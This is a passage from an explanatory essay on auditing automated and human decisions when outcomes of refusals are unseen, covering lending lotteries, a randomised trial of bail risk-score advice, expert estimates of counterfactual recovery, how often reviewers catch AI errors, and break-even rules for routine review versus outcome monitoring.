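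But that result would only confirm what the lender already believes, and the lender could gain more by finding applicants it should have approved. In the earlier breakdown by income, only 2 of the 50 refused high-income applicants would have defaulted, so approving all 50 would have earned 38,000. A lottery limited to that group would make a profit. A draw of 40 from all 400 would include only about five high-income applicants, too few to reveal much.

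Approving borderline cases more often saves money even when estimating the overall rate. Suppose the lender can sort the 400 into a borderline half, of whom one in six would default, and a riskier half, of whom one in three would. On average, loans to the borderline half break even and loans to the riskier half lose 1,000 each. Approving 20 applicants at random from each half costs 20,000, while approving 60 from the borderline half and 15 from the riskier half costs 15,000.

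The analyst then has to reweight the results to correct for the uneven draw. If 10 of the 60 borderline borrowers and 5 of the 15 riskier ones default, the simple average of 20% is too low. Each borderline borrower represents 3.33 applicants and each riskier one 13.33, so the defaults count as 33 and 67, or 100 out of 400 applicants, which is 25%. The interval is again about 12% to 38%, so the lender gets the same precision for three quarters of the cost. It can't save the other 15,000 by leaving out the riskier half, because it would then have no borrowers comparable to those applicants.

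### Lending in order to learn

A lender can also make test loans as an ordinary business investment. Suppose it thinks it equally likely that 90% or 70% of a new kind of applicant would repay. It would earn an average of 400 per loan in the first case and lose 800 in the second. The expected result is a loss of 200 per loan, so a lender that considered only the next loan would refuse all these applicants. But 50 test loans would cost 10,000 on average and would usually show which case is true. If another 1,000 such applicants are expected, the lender has an even chance of earning 400,000 from them, and it can refuse them if the test goes badly.

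Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, works out the best policy for applicants who all look alike. A repaid loan earns 1 − c, a default costs c and a refusal earns nothing, so c is the repayment rate at which the lender breaks even (83.3% for our lender). After n outcomes, with an estimated repayment rate of p, the value of continuing to lend is

p − c + γ × (p × value after a repayment + (1 − p) × value after a default)

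The first part, p − c, is the expected profit on the next loan. The rest is the value of deciding again with one more outcome on record, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later profits count for less. The lender should approve the applicant if the total is above zero, which can happen even when p is below c. The best policy starts out lenient and becomes stricter as outcomes accumulate, because each new one changes the estimate less and so gives the lender less reason to accept an expected loss.

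*Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (Wei, 2021) extends this to applicants with different features. If applicants fall into a limited number of types, the best policy runs a separate calculation for each. Both papers assume the lender learns from each loan before deciding on the next. But a lender that waits 24 months for outcomes would have to choose thousands of loans before the first results came in.

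None of this requires any randomness, which is a problem for an auditor. Once the value of continuing falls to zero, the lender refuses every applicant of that type and sees no more outcomes, so it has no reason to change its mind. A type of applicant who would mostly repay could be shut out permanently because the first few borrowers happened to default. That can be the most profitable policy for a lender that discounts future profits. Wei proves that a lender that cares only about its average profit over an unlimited future should always keep some chance of approving, because the cost of occasional test loans then becomes negligible.

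A fixed cut-off can also make it harder to find a better policy later. Wei describes a result by Kilbertus and colleagues, who studied how to learn a new policy from the records an old one produced. If the old policy was a fixed rule, the people setting later policies may never find the best one, but they can if the old policy gave every kind of applicant some chance of approval.

### Randomising the advice instead of the decision

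Some decisions are too serious to make at random. Ben-Michael and colleagues randomise only whether the judge sees an algorithm's recommendation, and the judge decides every case. This reveals less than randomising the decisions themselves would, but it can still show whether seeing the recommendation improves the judge's decisions.

Suppose a court hears 2,000 cases, and a coin toss determines whether the judge sees the advice, giving 1,000 cases with it and 1,000 without. The judge either releases the defendant on a signature or demands cash bail. Let G be the number of defendants in each group who would behave well if released on a signature. Nobody knows G, but it should be about the same in both groups because cases were assigned at random.

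| Per 1,000 defendants | Without advice | With advice | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Released, behaves well | 600 | 630 | +30 |
| Released, offends (false approval) | 100 | 90 | −10 |
| Cash bail, would have behaved well (false refusal) | G − 600 | G − 630 | −30 |
| Cash bail, would have offended | 900 − G | 910 − G | +10 |

The court's records contain only the first two rows. They imply that G is between 630 and 900, so the judge's error rate is between 13% and 40% without the advice and between 9% and 36% with it. Those ranges mostly overlap, but the difference between the error rates doesn't depend on G. Everyone who would behave well is either released or given needless cash bail, so 30 more good releases mean 30 fewer false refusals. The advice also prevents 10 false approvals, so the error rate falls by 4 percentage points.

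If ℓ is again the weight of a false refusal, the general formula is

change in loss = change in false approvals − ℓ × change in good approvals

One step in the published derivation has the wrong sign, but the final formula is correct. A real trial also has a margin of error because G is equal only on average.

The method allows the judge to use any information, recorded or not. But the advice must affect defendants' behaviour only by changing the decision between release and cash bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore assume that defendants don't know whether the judge saw a recommendation, or that knowing this wouldn't change their behaviour. That can be hard to ensure in open court. PBS Wisconsin describes a hearing in the county they studied where the official announced that he would "go along with the Public Safety Assessment".

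A bigger risk may come from the other conditions of release, such as drug testing or regular check-ins, which Ben-Michael and colleagues leave out of their analysis. If the advice changes how closely officials supervise released people, it can change how those people behave without changing the bail decision. The estimate would then mix the quality of the judge's decisions with the effect of supervision.

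### What happened in Dane County?

The researchers tried their method on a trial of the Public Safety Assessment, Dane County's risk-scoring tool. They analysed 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the trial's cases. The judge released 705 of 943 defendants on a signature without seeing the tool's recommendation, and 705 of 948 after seeing it, so the recommendation barely affected how many people the judge released. It had some effect on which ones, since the judge agreed with the tool in 76% of cases after seeing the recommendation and 70% without seeing it.

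Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in accuracy, whether they counted missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. This is good evidence against a large improvement but weak evidence against a small one. Although they call their estimates relatively precise, a simple comparison of two groups this size has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, before any adjustment for the defendants' features. Agreement with the tool rose by less than six points, so even if the advice had changed only those decisions and improved every one, the trial could easily have missed the benefit.

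The tool never decided alone in the trial, but the researchers could still bound how it would have compared with the judge. In the cases without advice, the judge released 195 people for whom the tool recommended cash bail, and demanded cash bail from 89 whom the tool would have released. Suppose 145 of the 195 behaved well. The tool would have imposed needless cash bail on those 145 and spared at most 89 others from it. It would therefore have made at least 56 more false refusals than the judge, however those 89 people would have behaved.

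In the real data, the tool alone would have led to significantly more false refusals for all three outcomes. Its overall error rate was also significantly higher for new violent crime. That is expected, because the tool recommended cash bail for 36% of defendants and only 5% committed a new violent crime. The number of false approvals generally didn't differ significantly. For new crimes of any kind, the data show the judge doing better only if a false refusal is at least 1.78 times as bad as a false approval, and are inconclusive below that. The researchers tried weights from 0.01 to 100 and found no evidence that the tool was better at any of them. Llama 3, an older language model, was also harsher than the judge when given the same information.

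Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, summarise the results of the whole trial, which ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The advice changed some decisions. Among defendants with the second-highest score for new crime, 45% were released on a signature when officials had the assessment, compared with 58% when they didn't. But across all defendants, 28% committed a new crime when officials had the assessment and 27% when they didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. Missed court dates, violent crime, time in jail and racial disparities didn't change significantly either.

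The researchers tentatively suggest two explanations. One is that the tool was poor at telling risky defendants from safe ones, since people with quite different scores missed court at similar rates. The other is that cash bail hardly deterred anyone. They estimate that the official's decision would change the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants, who would misbehave if released on a signature but not if they had to pay bail.

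The second explanation also shows a weakness in the accuracy measure. If a defendant would commit a crime with or without cash bail, Ben-Michael and colleagues' method counts cash bail as the correct decision, even though it doesn't prevent the crime. They acknowledge this, and say that accounting for both potential outcomes would generally require stronger assumptions. An audit could therefore find that a court's decisions had become more accurate even though crime had not fallen.

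### Can the New York simulations also be right?

In the New York simulations, an algorithm that replaced the judges greatly reduced missed court dates. The Dane County results don't contradict this, because the two comparisons differed in almost every way.

The New York algorithm learned from hundreds of thousands of local cases, whereas the Dane County tool used a short list of factors and fixed weights. The simulations also assumed that the algorithm's decisions would take effect, while officials in Dane County could ignore the advice and often did. A New York defendant in jail couldn't miss a court date, but many people in Dane County could pay bail and go home.

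Part of the Dane County tool's poor result against the judge may come from where its designers set the cut-off for recommending cash bail, not from how well it ranked defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the tool's actual recommendations. It recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in about 25%. Kleinberg and colleagues, by contrast, made their algorithm release as many people as the judges did. A stricter cut-off would have reduced the Dane County tool's false refusals.

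Both findings can therefore be true. A well-trained algorithm might make better decisions than judges, even if advice from a simpler tool does little to change judges' decisions. The trial needs fewer assumptions, but it tested only one tool in one county.

### What if people get used to the tool?

When a coin toss decides whether a judge uses the tool in each case, the same judge handles some cases with it and others without it. This is a problem if using the tool changes how the judge decides later cases. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such changes.

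Suppose a tool is right 80% of the time. When judges first see its advice, they agree with it 10 percentage points more often than they would without it. After they have seen it in every case for a long time, the increase is 30 points. In Wang and Baiocchi's simplest model, each additional point of agreement adds 0.6 points of accuracy (0.8 right minus 0.2 wrong), so the tool eventually makes judges 18 points more accurate. But in a trial where judges see the advice in a random half of cases, they get half as much practice with it, so their agreement rises by 20 points and the measured gain in accuracy is 12 points.

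A trial that shows judges a tool's advice only half the time will overestimate how useful the tool will be in daily use if judges start to ignore it after seeing it make mistakes, and will underestimate its usefulness if they gradually learn when to trust it.

Ben-Michael and colleagues assume that earlier advice doesn't affect later decisions, and study only first arrests to make this more plausible. That avoids counting the same person repeatedly, but a judge can still learn about the tool from one defendant's case and use that knowledge in the next. Wang and Baiocchi note that an earlier analysis of the same trial found no sign of such effects, although its test may have been too weak to detect them.

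They propose randomising decision-makers instead of cases. One group always has the tool, a second never has it, a third starts using it at staggered dates, and a fourth starts with it and loses it at staggered dates. Comparing long-time users with people who have just started shows the effect of habit. Comparing people who have just lost the tool with people who never had it shows whether using it has weakened or improved their own judgment.

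This design needs many more decision-makers than most courts have. In a simulation where judges came to rely on the tool more over time and habit had a strong influence, the design needed at least 175 decision-makers to estimate the average effect more accurately than case-by-case randomisation. When habit had a weak influence, it needed more than 3,600. A county with a few bail officials would do better to randomise cases and check whether the results change during the trial.

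### Who bears the risk?

Lending by lottery puts the borrower's credit record at risk as well as the lender's money. In the first lottery, 40 people received loans that the lender would normally have refused them, and 10 defaulted while 30 repaid. All 40 had asked for the money, which makes the risk easier to justify. The lender could limit the harm by offering smaller loans, although repayment of a small loan is only a proxy for repayment of a large one. Where the law requires lenders to check that borrowers can afford a loan, the lottery can include only people who pass that check.

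The lottery doesn't have to refuse anyone the lender would have approved, since the lender already learns how those people repay. An applicant who loses the draw is therefore no worse off than under the normal policy. Luck already decides many applications, because our lender's lenient officer approves 80% of applicants and its strict officer 40%, but an applicant who loses the draw might still complain that somebody with an identical file got a loan by luck. The odds in a deliberate lottery are known, which makes its results easy to analyse.

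Bail is different because a random release can endanger people who never agreed to take part, such as a victim of domestic violence. A judge who has concluded that a defendant is dangerous can't reasonably release them at random, and a court that must decide each case on its merits may have no legal power to do so. Such cases have to stay out of the lottery, and auditors have to treat their outcomes as unknown. Suppose the lender excludes its 100 riskiest applicants in the same way. If a lottery showed that exactly 60 of the other 300 refused applicants would default, the overall default rate could still be anywhere from 9% to 19%, depending on how many of the excluded 100 would default.

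Randomising advice avoids most of these difficulties. Ben-Michael and colleagues point out that researchers can do this even where the law requires a human to make the final decision. Some defendants may still get a worse decision because the judge did or didn't see the advice. The usual defence is that nobody knows beforehand which group will do better, and that adopting a tool without a trial exposes everyone to the same uncertainty without measuring its effects. In Harvard Law Today's *Transforming law into a science*, Jim Greiner, one of the Dane County researchers, argues that law should follow medicine in relying more on randomised trials and less on personal experience.

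Medical researchers normally ask patients for consent before a trial, but this is harder to do in court. A defendant in custody may not feel free to say no, and telling people whether the judge has seen the advice could change their behaviour and bias the comparison. A court could announce that a trial is under way without revealing who is in which group, which respects defendants more than secrecy would but still doesn't let them choose whether to take part.

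Exposing people to an experiment is also harder to justify if its results won't affect what happens next. Dane County planned to provide the assessment for every eligible defendant in custody from January 3, 2020 (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*). The researchers still had two years of follow-up to do, and the summary of their final report, which found no benefit, is dated January 2024.

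## What does reviewing individual cases catch that outcomes miss, and the reverse?

A reviewer who rereads a refused application can immediately correct a mistake that repayment records never show, such as a credit report that belongs to someone else with the same name. The reviewer can also identify an officer who refused a woman because she was pregnant, if the officer's notes give that reason.

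Now suppose 200 of the lender's borrowers work in seasonal tourism. The officers expect 5% of them to default, but 14% do. Every file looks sound, and a reviewer who shares the officers' view of tourism would have approved the same loans. The error shows only when someone counts the defaults and finds 28 instead of the expected 10.

### Good outcomes from bad decisions

If the lender earns 1,000 per repaid loan and loses 5,000 per default, as before, a loan with a 28% risk of default loses 680 on average. But 72% of these borrowers repay, so most of these bad decisions look good if the lender judges each one by whether the borrower repaid. A loan with a 2% risk earns 880 on average, but one in 50 of these borrowers defaults, which makes a good decision look bad.

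Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, makes the general point that an outcome depends partly on luck, which the decision-maker doesn't control. Luck also affects the share of "right" decisions in the running example, because a sensible refusal counts as a mistake whenever the applicant would have repaid.

Luck matters less over many cases. If the lender makes 100 loans with a 28% risk, it can expect between about 19 and 37 defaults, and even 19 defaults would put it above its break-even rate of 16.7%. But a larger sample averages out only the luck that varies from one borrower to the next. If the largest employer in town closes, many borrowers default together, and a bigger sample from the same town doesn't help. Helzner adds that outcomes are a fair direct measure of decision quality only under strong assumptions, for example that the decision-maker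 has suitable incentives and enough information to learn the real probabilities.

An alternative is to have experts write down the correct decision for each case. Helzner considered this for a study of insurance claims but found it impractical, because it would be expensive and the answers would depend on which experts took part. The paper instead measures how closely a decision-maker's choices follow a stated standard of consistency. This requires neither outcomes nor a list of correct decisions, but a lender can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong about who will repay.

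Reviewing the steps that led to an outcome can reveal risky decisions even when the outcome was good. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, replayed 300 medical cases to AI systems, releasing test results in the order doctors could have known them. At each step of a run, a system chose tests and treatments and decided whether the patient could go home. A language model rated the harm each decision could have caused, and clinicians rated a sample to calibrate its figures. In 96 admissions to a Chinese cardiology department, 55.2% of the runs that ended in an acceptable diagnosis included a decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm. Many of these decisions left out an urgent treatment or test, but an audit of final diagnoses would have counted all these runs as successes.

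The figure was 76.2% for a set of American admissions and 39.6% for a set of written case descriptions. The share of individual decisions that were unsafe could be much lower. The Chinese admissions had about four decisions each before the final one, so if unsafe decisions occurred independently, a rate of one in five would be enough to produce the 55.2%. The raters also knew the final diagnosis, which can make an earlier omission look more obvious than it was, although they had been warned about this. The language model's ratings differed from the clinicians' more on potential harm than on anything else they rated.

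### Asking experts about outcomes nobody saw

Reviewers might also help with selective labels by estimating what would have happened under the other decision. The most thorough attempt concerns patients who stay in a coma after a cardiac arrest. Doctors often withdraw life support from these patients because they expect no recovery. The patients then die, so nobody learns whether they would have recovered.

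Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, studied 2,391 patients at one American hospital. For 1,431, the outcome with full treatment was unknown. Doctors had withdrawn life support from 867, and the other 564 had died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, possibly after doctors held back some treatments. The researchers recruited 38 experts from several countries, who met by video in groups of three or four. They saw a summary of each case with the original brain scans and recordings of brain activity, and could ask for anything else in the record. Each expert then independently estimated the patient's chance of waking up and leaving hospital alive if life support had continued, choosing from seven ranges. The reviews took 1,032 hours of expert time, or about 43 minutes per patient.

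All the experts put the chance of recovery below 1% for 518 patients (36%), and all put it at 1% or more for 227 (16%). For the other 686 (48%), some experts put it below 1% and others did not. Every expert gave a chance below 10% for 86% of the patients, so they mostly agreed that recovery was unlikely. They often disagreed about whether the chance was negligible, which can matter a great deal to a family deciding whether to continue.

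The study's main finding is that, for 64% of these patients, at least one expert estimated a chance of 1% or more. That share would probably rise with more experts per case, because a patient counts if just one expert gives such an estimate.

To check the estimates, the researchers showed the same experts 34 cases again at least a year later, and the typical answer didn't change. They also mixed in 30 patients who had recovered, without telling the experts the outcome. The median estimate for these patients was above 50%, and no expert went below the range of 25% to 50%. This second check couldn't expose an expert who was too optimistic, because all 30 patients recovered. It was also probably easy to pass, because the experts saw these patients' records up to discharge, when signs of recovery would be plain.

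Elmer and colleagues acknowledge that they can't reliably assess the accuracy of most of the estimates. The experts knew that the patients had died, and they had trained in hospitals where withdrawing treatment hides any mistaken prognosis. Loan officers have the same problem. Asking them about the 400 refusals would be much cheaper than a lottery, but they might repeat the belief that led to the refusals.

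Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, used the experts' estimates to train and compare prediction models. Their version of the data had 1,068 patients with known outcomes and 1,429 with estimates only:

| Model | AUC, known outcomes | Squared error, known outcomes | Average gap from experts, unknown outcomes |
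| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neural network, known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 points |
| Neural network, pulled strongly towards experts | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 points |
| Decision trees, known outcomes only | 0.871 | 0.120 | 41 points |
| Decision trees, with experts' average estimates | 0.878 | 0.173 | 16 points |

For patients with unknown outcomes, the first neural network predicted a far higher chance of recovery than the experts did, while the second predicted a very low chance for nearly all of them. Hospitals using these models could treat such patients quite differently, but an auditor who looked only at the AUC would consider the two networks equally good.

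Matching the experts made the models less accurate on known outcomes, which Shen and colleagues describe as an explicit trade-off. The second network's squared error on those outcomes was 0.407, compared with 0.25 for giving every patient a 50% chance. The experts' estimates were only part of the cause, because training also gave each known bad outcome 32 times the normal weight, which pushes the network's predictions down with or without expert advice. The decision trees had no such weighting and lost much less accuracy. Part of the loss may come from the models having only nine features, such as age and heart rhythm, so they couldn't easily separate patients who recovered from similar-looking patients whom the experts thought hopeless.

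The last column measures agreement with experts, not accuracy. If the experts were too pessimistic about these 1,429 patients, the model that agrees most with the experts is the least accurate.

### When the model is better than its reviewer

Suppose a model is right about 95% of cases and a reviewer about 80%, and they make their mistakes independently. In 1,000 cases, the results would be:

| | Reviewer right | Reviewer wrong |
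| --- | --- | --- |
| Model right | 760 | 190 |
| Model wrong | 40 | 10 |

The model and the reviewer disagree about 230 cases, and the model is right in 190 of those, or 83%. An auditor who treated every disagreement as a model error would report an error rate of 23% instead of 5%. If the reviewer made the final decision, accuracy would fall from 95% to 80%.

The ten cases that the model and the reviewer both get wrong look correct, because the two agree. Assuming that their errors are independent is optimistic, since people and models often learn from the same records. If the reviewer shared 30 of the model's 50 mistakes, disagreement would reveal only the other 20.

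A high rate of agreement can mean very little. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) gives the example of two graders who pass everything, so they agree 100% of the time but detect no faults. In another of Jarmak's examples, two graders each pass 90 of 100 items. They both pass 85, both fail 5 and disagree about 10. They agree on 90% of items, but they would agree on 82% by chance. Kappa, a common measure of agreement, divides their improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible, which gives (90 − 82) / (100 − 82), or 0.44.

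*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes critics who argue that adding a human reviewer to a consistently better AI introduces noise. The table supports them when the reviewer and the AI make the same forecast from the same information. But a reviewer who discovers that a credit report belongs to someone else is correcting the model's information, and can be right even if the model is much better at forecasting. A reviewer's disagreement therefore deserves more weight when it comes with a reason someone can check than when it is just a different hunch.

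### How often do reviewers notice that the AI is wrong?

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this with 48 participants, whom they call physicians although 18 were final-year medical students. Each person classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from a system said to have been 96% accurate in validation. The researchers had set the advice by hand so that it was right for nine of the first ten sounds, six of the next ten, five of the next ten and none of the last ten.

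Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every piece of advice in the last block was wrong, so 58% is also the share of bad advice they rejected. Half of the participants gave their own answer before seeing the advice, and the accuracy of those first answers didn't fall significantly, so the sounds weren't getting harder. These participants had often been right and then changed their minds. In the last block they scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice straight away, even though answering first is supposed to make people less likely to follow bad advice.

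Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 reported it when the researchers asked directly about changes. Their confidence in their own unassisted answers had fallen, even though those answers were no worse.

Review limited the damage in each of the last three blocks, where participants were more accurate than the advice they received. In the first block, participants were 81% accurate and the advice was 90% accurate, so their review would have made a good system less accurate.

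Outcome records would have exposed this failure quickly. A system that is right 96% of the time has less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of making four or more mistakes in ten cases, so anyone who saw the true diagnoses would have had strong evidence of a fault by the end of the second block. But a clinic might wait a long time for those diagnoses, and might confirm them only for the patients it sent for further tests. The experiment was also artificial, because the system's accuracy collapsed within 40 cases and the participants couldn't examine a patient.

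Other studies also find that people miss many errors. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites mammogram research from 2004 in which experienced physicians failed to overrule wrong advice in 33% to 48% of cases. *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, describes a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received suggestions with deliberate errors still reasoned significantly worse than those who received correct ones. Chen and colleagues cite a real deployment in which 67 of 115 harmful AI recommendations reached the final clinical record.

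A clearer display may not be enough either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested ways to present the multi-step work of AI agents. A new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but it did not meaningfully change their accuracy.

Results were better in child welfare. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, summarise two studies of hotline workers who decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate. In one, workers were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. In the other, the gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases went forward was 9% with the workers' judgment, compared with 20% for the algorithm alone, though a smaller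 gap doesn't by itself show that the workers chose the right children. The workers probably did better than the participants in the heart-sound experiment because they knew what the caller had reported and could check the score against information it lacked. The participants in the heart-sound experiment had only the recording.

Discretion can also do harm. Lee and colleagues cite a bail reform in Kentucky under which judges more often overrode the recommended default to impose harsher conditions on Black defendants than on comparable white defendants.

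Their own experiment covered 19,545 applications to a selective American university. Admissions officers saw a score from one of two equally accurate models, chosen at random. The models put more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking, but seeing the more favourable score made no meaningful difference to an applicant's chance of admission. This shows that the officers weren't swayed by arbitrary differences between models, but not that they could recognise a bad score, because officers who ignored the scores would have produced the same result.

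Noticing an error is also only part of correcting it. In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues took 150 cases in which an AI system had made its first mistake and gave the system different kinds of feedback. Telling it only to reconsider fixed 24.8% of the mistakes, while explaining the problem and the right action fixed 73.6%. But within the next two steps, the systems made a new, potentially unsafe decision in 30.2% of the cases with a full explanation, compared with 19.7% of the cases where they were only told to reconsider.

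### Measuring errors with a sample of reviews

Reviewers can also provide statistics about a system without checking every case. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes legal scholar Nicholson Price's proposal that experts audit random samples of a medical AI's work over time. The source of such a sample affects what it can measure.

Suppose the lender's software looks for wrong data in 1,000 files and flags 100 of them. Reviewers check 50 of the flagged files at random and find a real error in 40, so about 80 of the 100 flags are correct and 20 are false alarms. They also check 90 of the 900 unflagged files and find errors in 3, which suggests the software missed about 30. It therefore caught about 80 of 110 errors, or 73%. If the reviewers had checked only flagged files, they could have estimated the false alarms but not the misses.

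The estimate of misses is imprecise because errors are rare among unflagged files. With 3 errors in 90 files, the 95% confidence interval for missed errors in all 900 unflagged files is about 6 to 85. The software's catch rate could therefore be as low as 48% or as high as 93%, even before allowing for chance among the flagged files. If the reviewers had found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 divided by the number of files checked. Here that is 3/90, or about 30 missed errors in the 900 files.

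Jarmak illustrates the same difficulty with a random sample of 100 outputs that contains only two defects. Missing one of them changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Reviewing more of the suspicious cases helps, but the analyst then has to reweight the results, as with the lender's uneven lottery.

Reviewers' own mistakes distort these figures too. If c is the share of real errors they catch, and f is the share of clean files in which they wrongly report an error, then

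true error rate = (reported error rate − f) / (c − f)

If c is 80% and f is 2%, the reported error rate of 3.3% among unflagged files is corrected to 1.7%, and the estimated number of missed errors falls from 30 to 15.

One way to measure c and f is to plant known errors. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) does this with an AI reviewer that checks short reports on company accounts. Each report has either no error or one planted error, such as transposed digits or a figure from the wrong period, and the correct figures are on record. A lender could similarly plant wrong salaries in test files. The result applies only to the kinds of error the experimenters thought to plant.

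All of this works only when a reviewer can look up the answer, such as an applicant's salary, so it can't replace the lottery for estimating how many refused applicants would have defaulted. Even expert labels may contain mistakes, and *Beyond accuracy* (2026) acknowledges this about the human-coded categories it uses to test an AI model for public services.

### Sending reviewers to the likeliest errors

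Random samples are good for measuring errors but inefficient for correcting them, because most sampled cases are fine. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes a way to choose cases that may involve discrimination. The method scores each candidate twice, once with their real details and once with protected attributes, such as sex and race, changed to those of the advantaged group. It then ranks candidates by how much the two scores differ.

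In the main test, reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest changes covered 55% of the harmed candidates. Reviewing people because they belonged to a disadvantaged group covered only 6% for the same effort. But the advantage shrank as the target rose:

| Share of harmed candidates covered | Decisions to review, ranked by score change | Decisions to review, by group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1% | 32% |
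| 80% | 34% | 57% |
| 90% | 54% | 64% |

These results depend on the definition of harm. Barach counts a candidate as harmed if their rejection turns into an acceptance when the method changes the protected attributes. The two scores that produce the ranking therefore also determine who counts as harmed, and can be used to list every harmed candidate directly. That list would contain only 0.9% of decisions, so there would be no need to review 34% or 54% of them.

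The definition also doesn't cover a qualified candidate whom the software rejected because it misread a CV, or one who lost out through a feature correlated with sex, such as working hours. After Barach reversed every decision that the protected attributes had changed, the software still accepted women at only 45% of the rate for men, up from 8%. No employer or reviewer took part in the tests. The main test used American census data rather than hiring records, and treated an income above $50,000 as being accepted for a job. A second test used criminal risk scores.

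Reviewing only the cases that a tool flags misses the errors it fails to flag, so it makes sense to keep some ordinary review. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this for SNAP, the American food assistance programme. When the AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions met the target by reviewing flagged cases alone, and 25 did so by combining this with ordinary review. With perfect flagging, the numbers were 21 and 27. The simulation normally assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors the AI flags, which may be optimistic given how often people in the experiments missed mistakes. When reviewers corrected only 60%, the numbers were 17 and 24.

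## When could outcome monitoring take the place of routine review?

Routine review means reviewing every decision individually, whether or not the person affected asks for it. A lender could instead let its software decide, record the outcomes, and change the software when they get worse.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) call the first approach "real-time oversight", because someone can correct a single output before it does harm. They call the second "systemic oversight", in which someone uses data from many cases to retrain or redesign the system. They argue that effective oversight often needs both, plus compliance checks. But reviewers cost money, and they sometimes make good decisions worse.

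### A break-even rule

On average, reviewing a decision pays when

e × r × h > c + (1 − e) × w × k

The left side is the benefit of a review, where e is the system's error rate, r is the share of errors that reviewers catch, and h is the harm avoided by catching one. The right side is the cost of a review, c, plus the harm reviewers do by overturning correct decisions, where w is the share of correct decisions they overturn and k is the harm from each.

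Suppose reviewers catch 30% of errors and overturn 2% of correct decisions, a mistake of either kind does 1,000 worth of harm, and a review costs 20. Review then pays if the error rate is above 12.5%. The lender's possible error rates give these results:

| Assumption about refused applicants | Error rate | Benefit per review | Cost and harm per review | Net |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None, best case for the lender | 3% | 9 | 39 | −30 |
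| One to six times as risky as approved applicants, best case | 31% | 93 | 34 | +59 |
| The truth | 33% | 99 | 33 | +66 |
| One to six times as risky, worst case | 41% | 123 | 32 | +91 |
| None, worst case | 43% | 129 | 31 | +98 |

The records can't show whether review is worth its cost without some assumption about the refused applicants. Under the narrower assumption, review is worth its cost across the whole range of possible error rates. An auditor who looked only at approved loans would estimate the error rate at 5%, calculate that each review loses 24, and recommend dropping review. At the true error rate, following that advice would cost the lender and its applicants about 66,000 for every 1,000 applications.

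The case for dropping review therefore depends on how many of the 400 refused applicants would have defaulted, which is unknown because of selective labels. The error rate is below 12.5% only if more than 305 of them were future defaulters, which is about 15 times the default rate among borrowers. The earlier lottery of 40 loans gave an estimate of 46 to 154, so even that small experiment would be enough to justify keeping review, provided the other values in the rule are right.

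The assumed cost of review may be too low. If a review costs 100 instead of 20, the break-even error rate rises to 37.5%, so review no longer pays at the true rate of 33%. The assumed skill of the reviewers is also optimistic. Among the 400 refusals, they would have to approve 90 of the 300 people who would repay and only 2 of the 100 who would default. Reviewers who see the same files as the original officers are unlikely to be that accurate. At the true error rate, review stops paying once they overturn more than about 12% of correct decisions.

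It helps to apply the rule to approvals and refusals separately. The lender knows that 5% of its approvals go wrong. If a default costs 5,000 and cancelling a good loan costs 1,000, as in the lottery example, reviewing an approval has an expected benefit of 75 and an expected cost of 39. So the lender can use its repayment records and an estimate of its reviewers' skill to decide whether to review approvals. It can't do the same for refusals, because their error rate could be anything from 0% to 100%.

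The rule compares review with doing nothing, but monitoring can lead to changes that reduce the error rate. If the lender learned that most refused high-income applicants would repay, it could approve all 50 of them and cut its errors from 330 to 284 per 1,000 applications. Review would still be worthwhile, because even approving everybody would leave 13% of decisions wrong, just above the break-even point. At these values, monitoring would make review unnecessary only if it led to better predictions, not just a more generous cut-off.

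### How many people are exposed before an alarm?

Suppose the lender makes 1,000 decisions a month and judges each loan after 12 months. By the time the first month's loans are all a year old, the same software has made decisions about another 12,000 people. If a fault has raised the error rate by 5 percentage points, about 600 of those people have received a wrong decision because of it.

More generally,

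people exposed = decisions per month × (months of delay + months to detect the fault + months to fix it)

Detection takes time because defaults vary by chance. A month's 600 loans normally produce about 30 defaults. If the lender sets its alarm at 41, it will get roughly one false alarm every three years. A rise in the default rate from 5% to 8% would have about an 87% chance of setting off the alarm in the first month's results. A rise to 6% would have only a 22% chance, so the lender would need four or five months of results on average to detect it. More than 15,000 people would have passed through the system by then.

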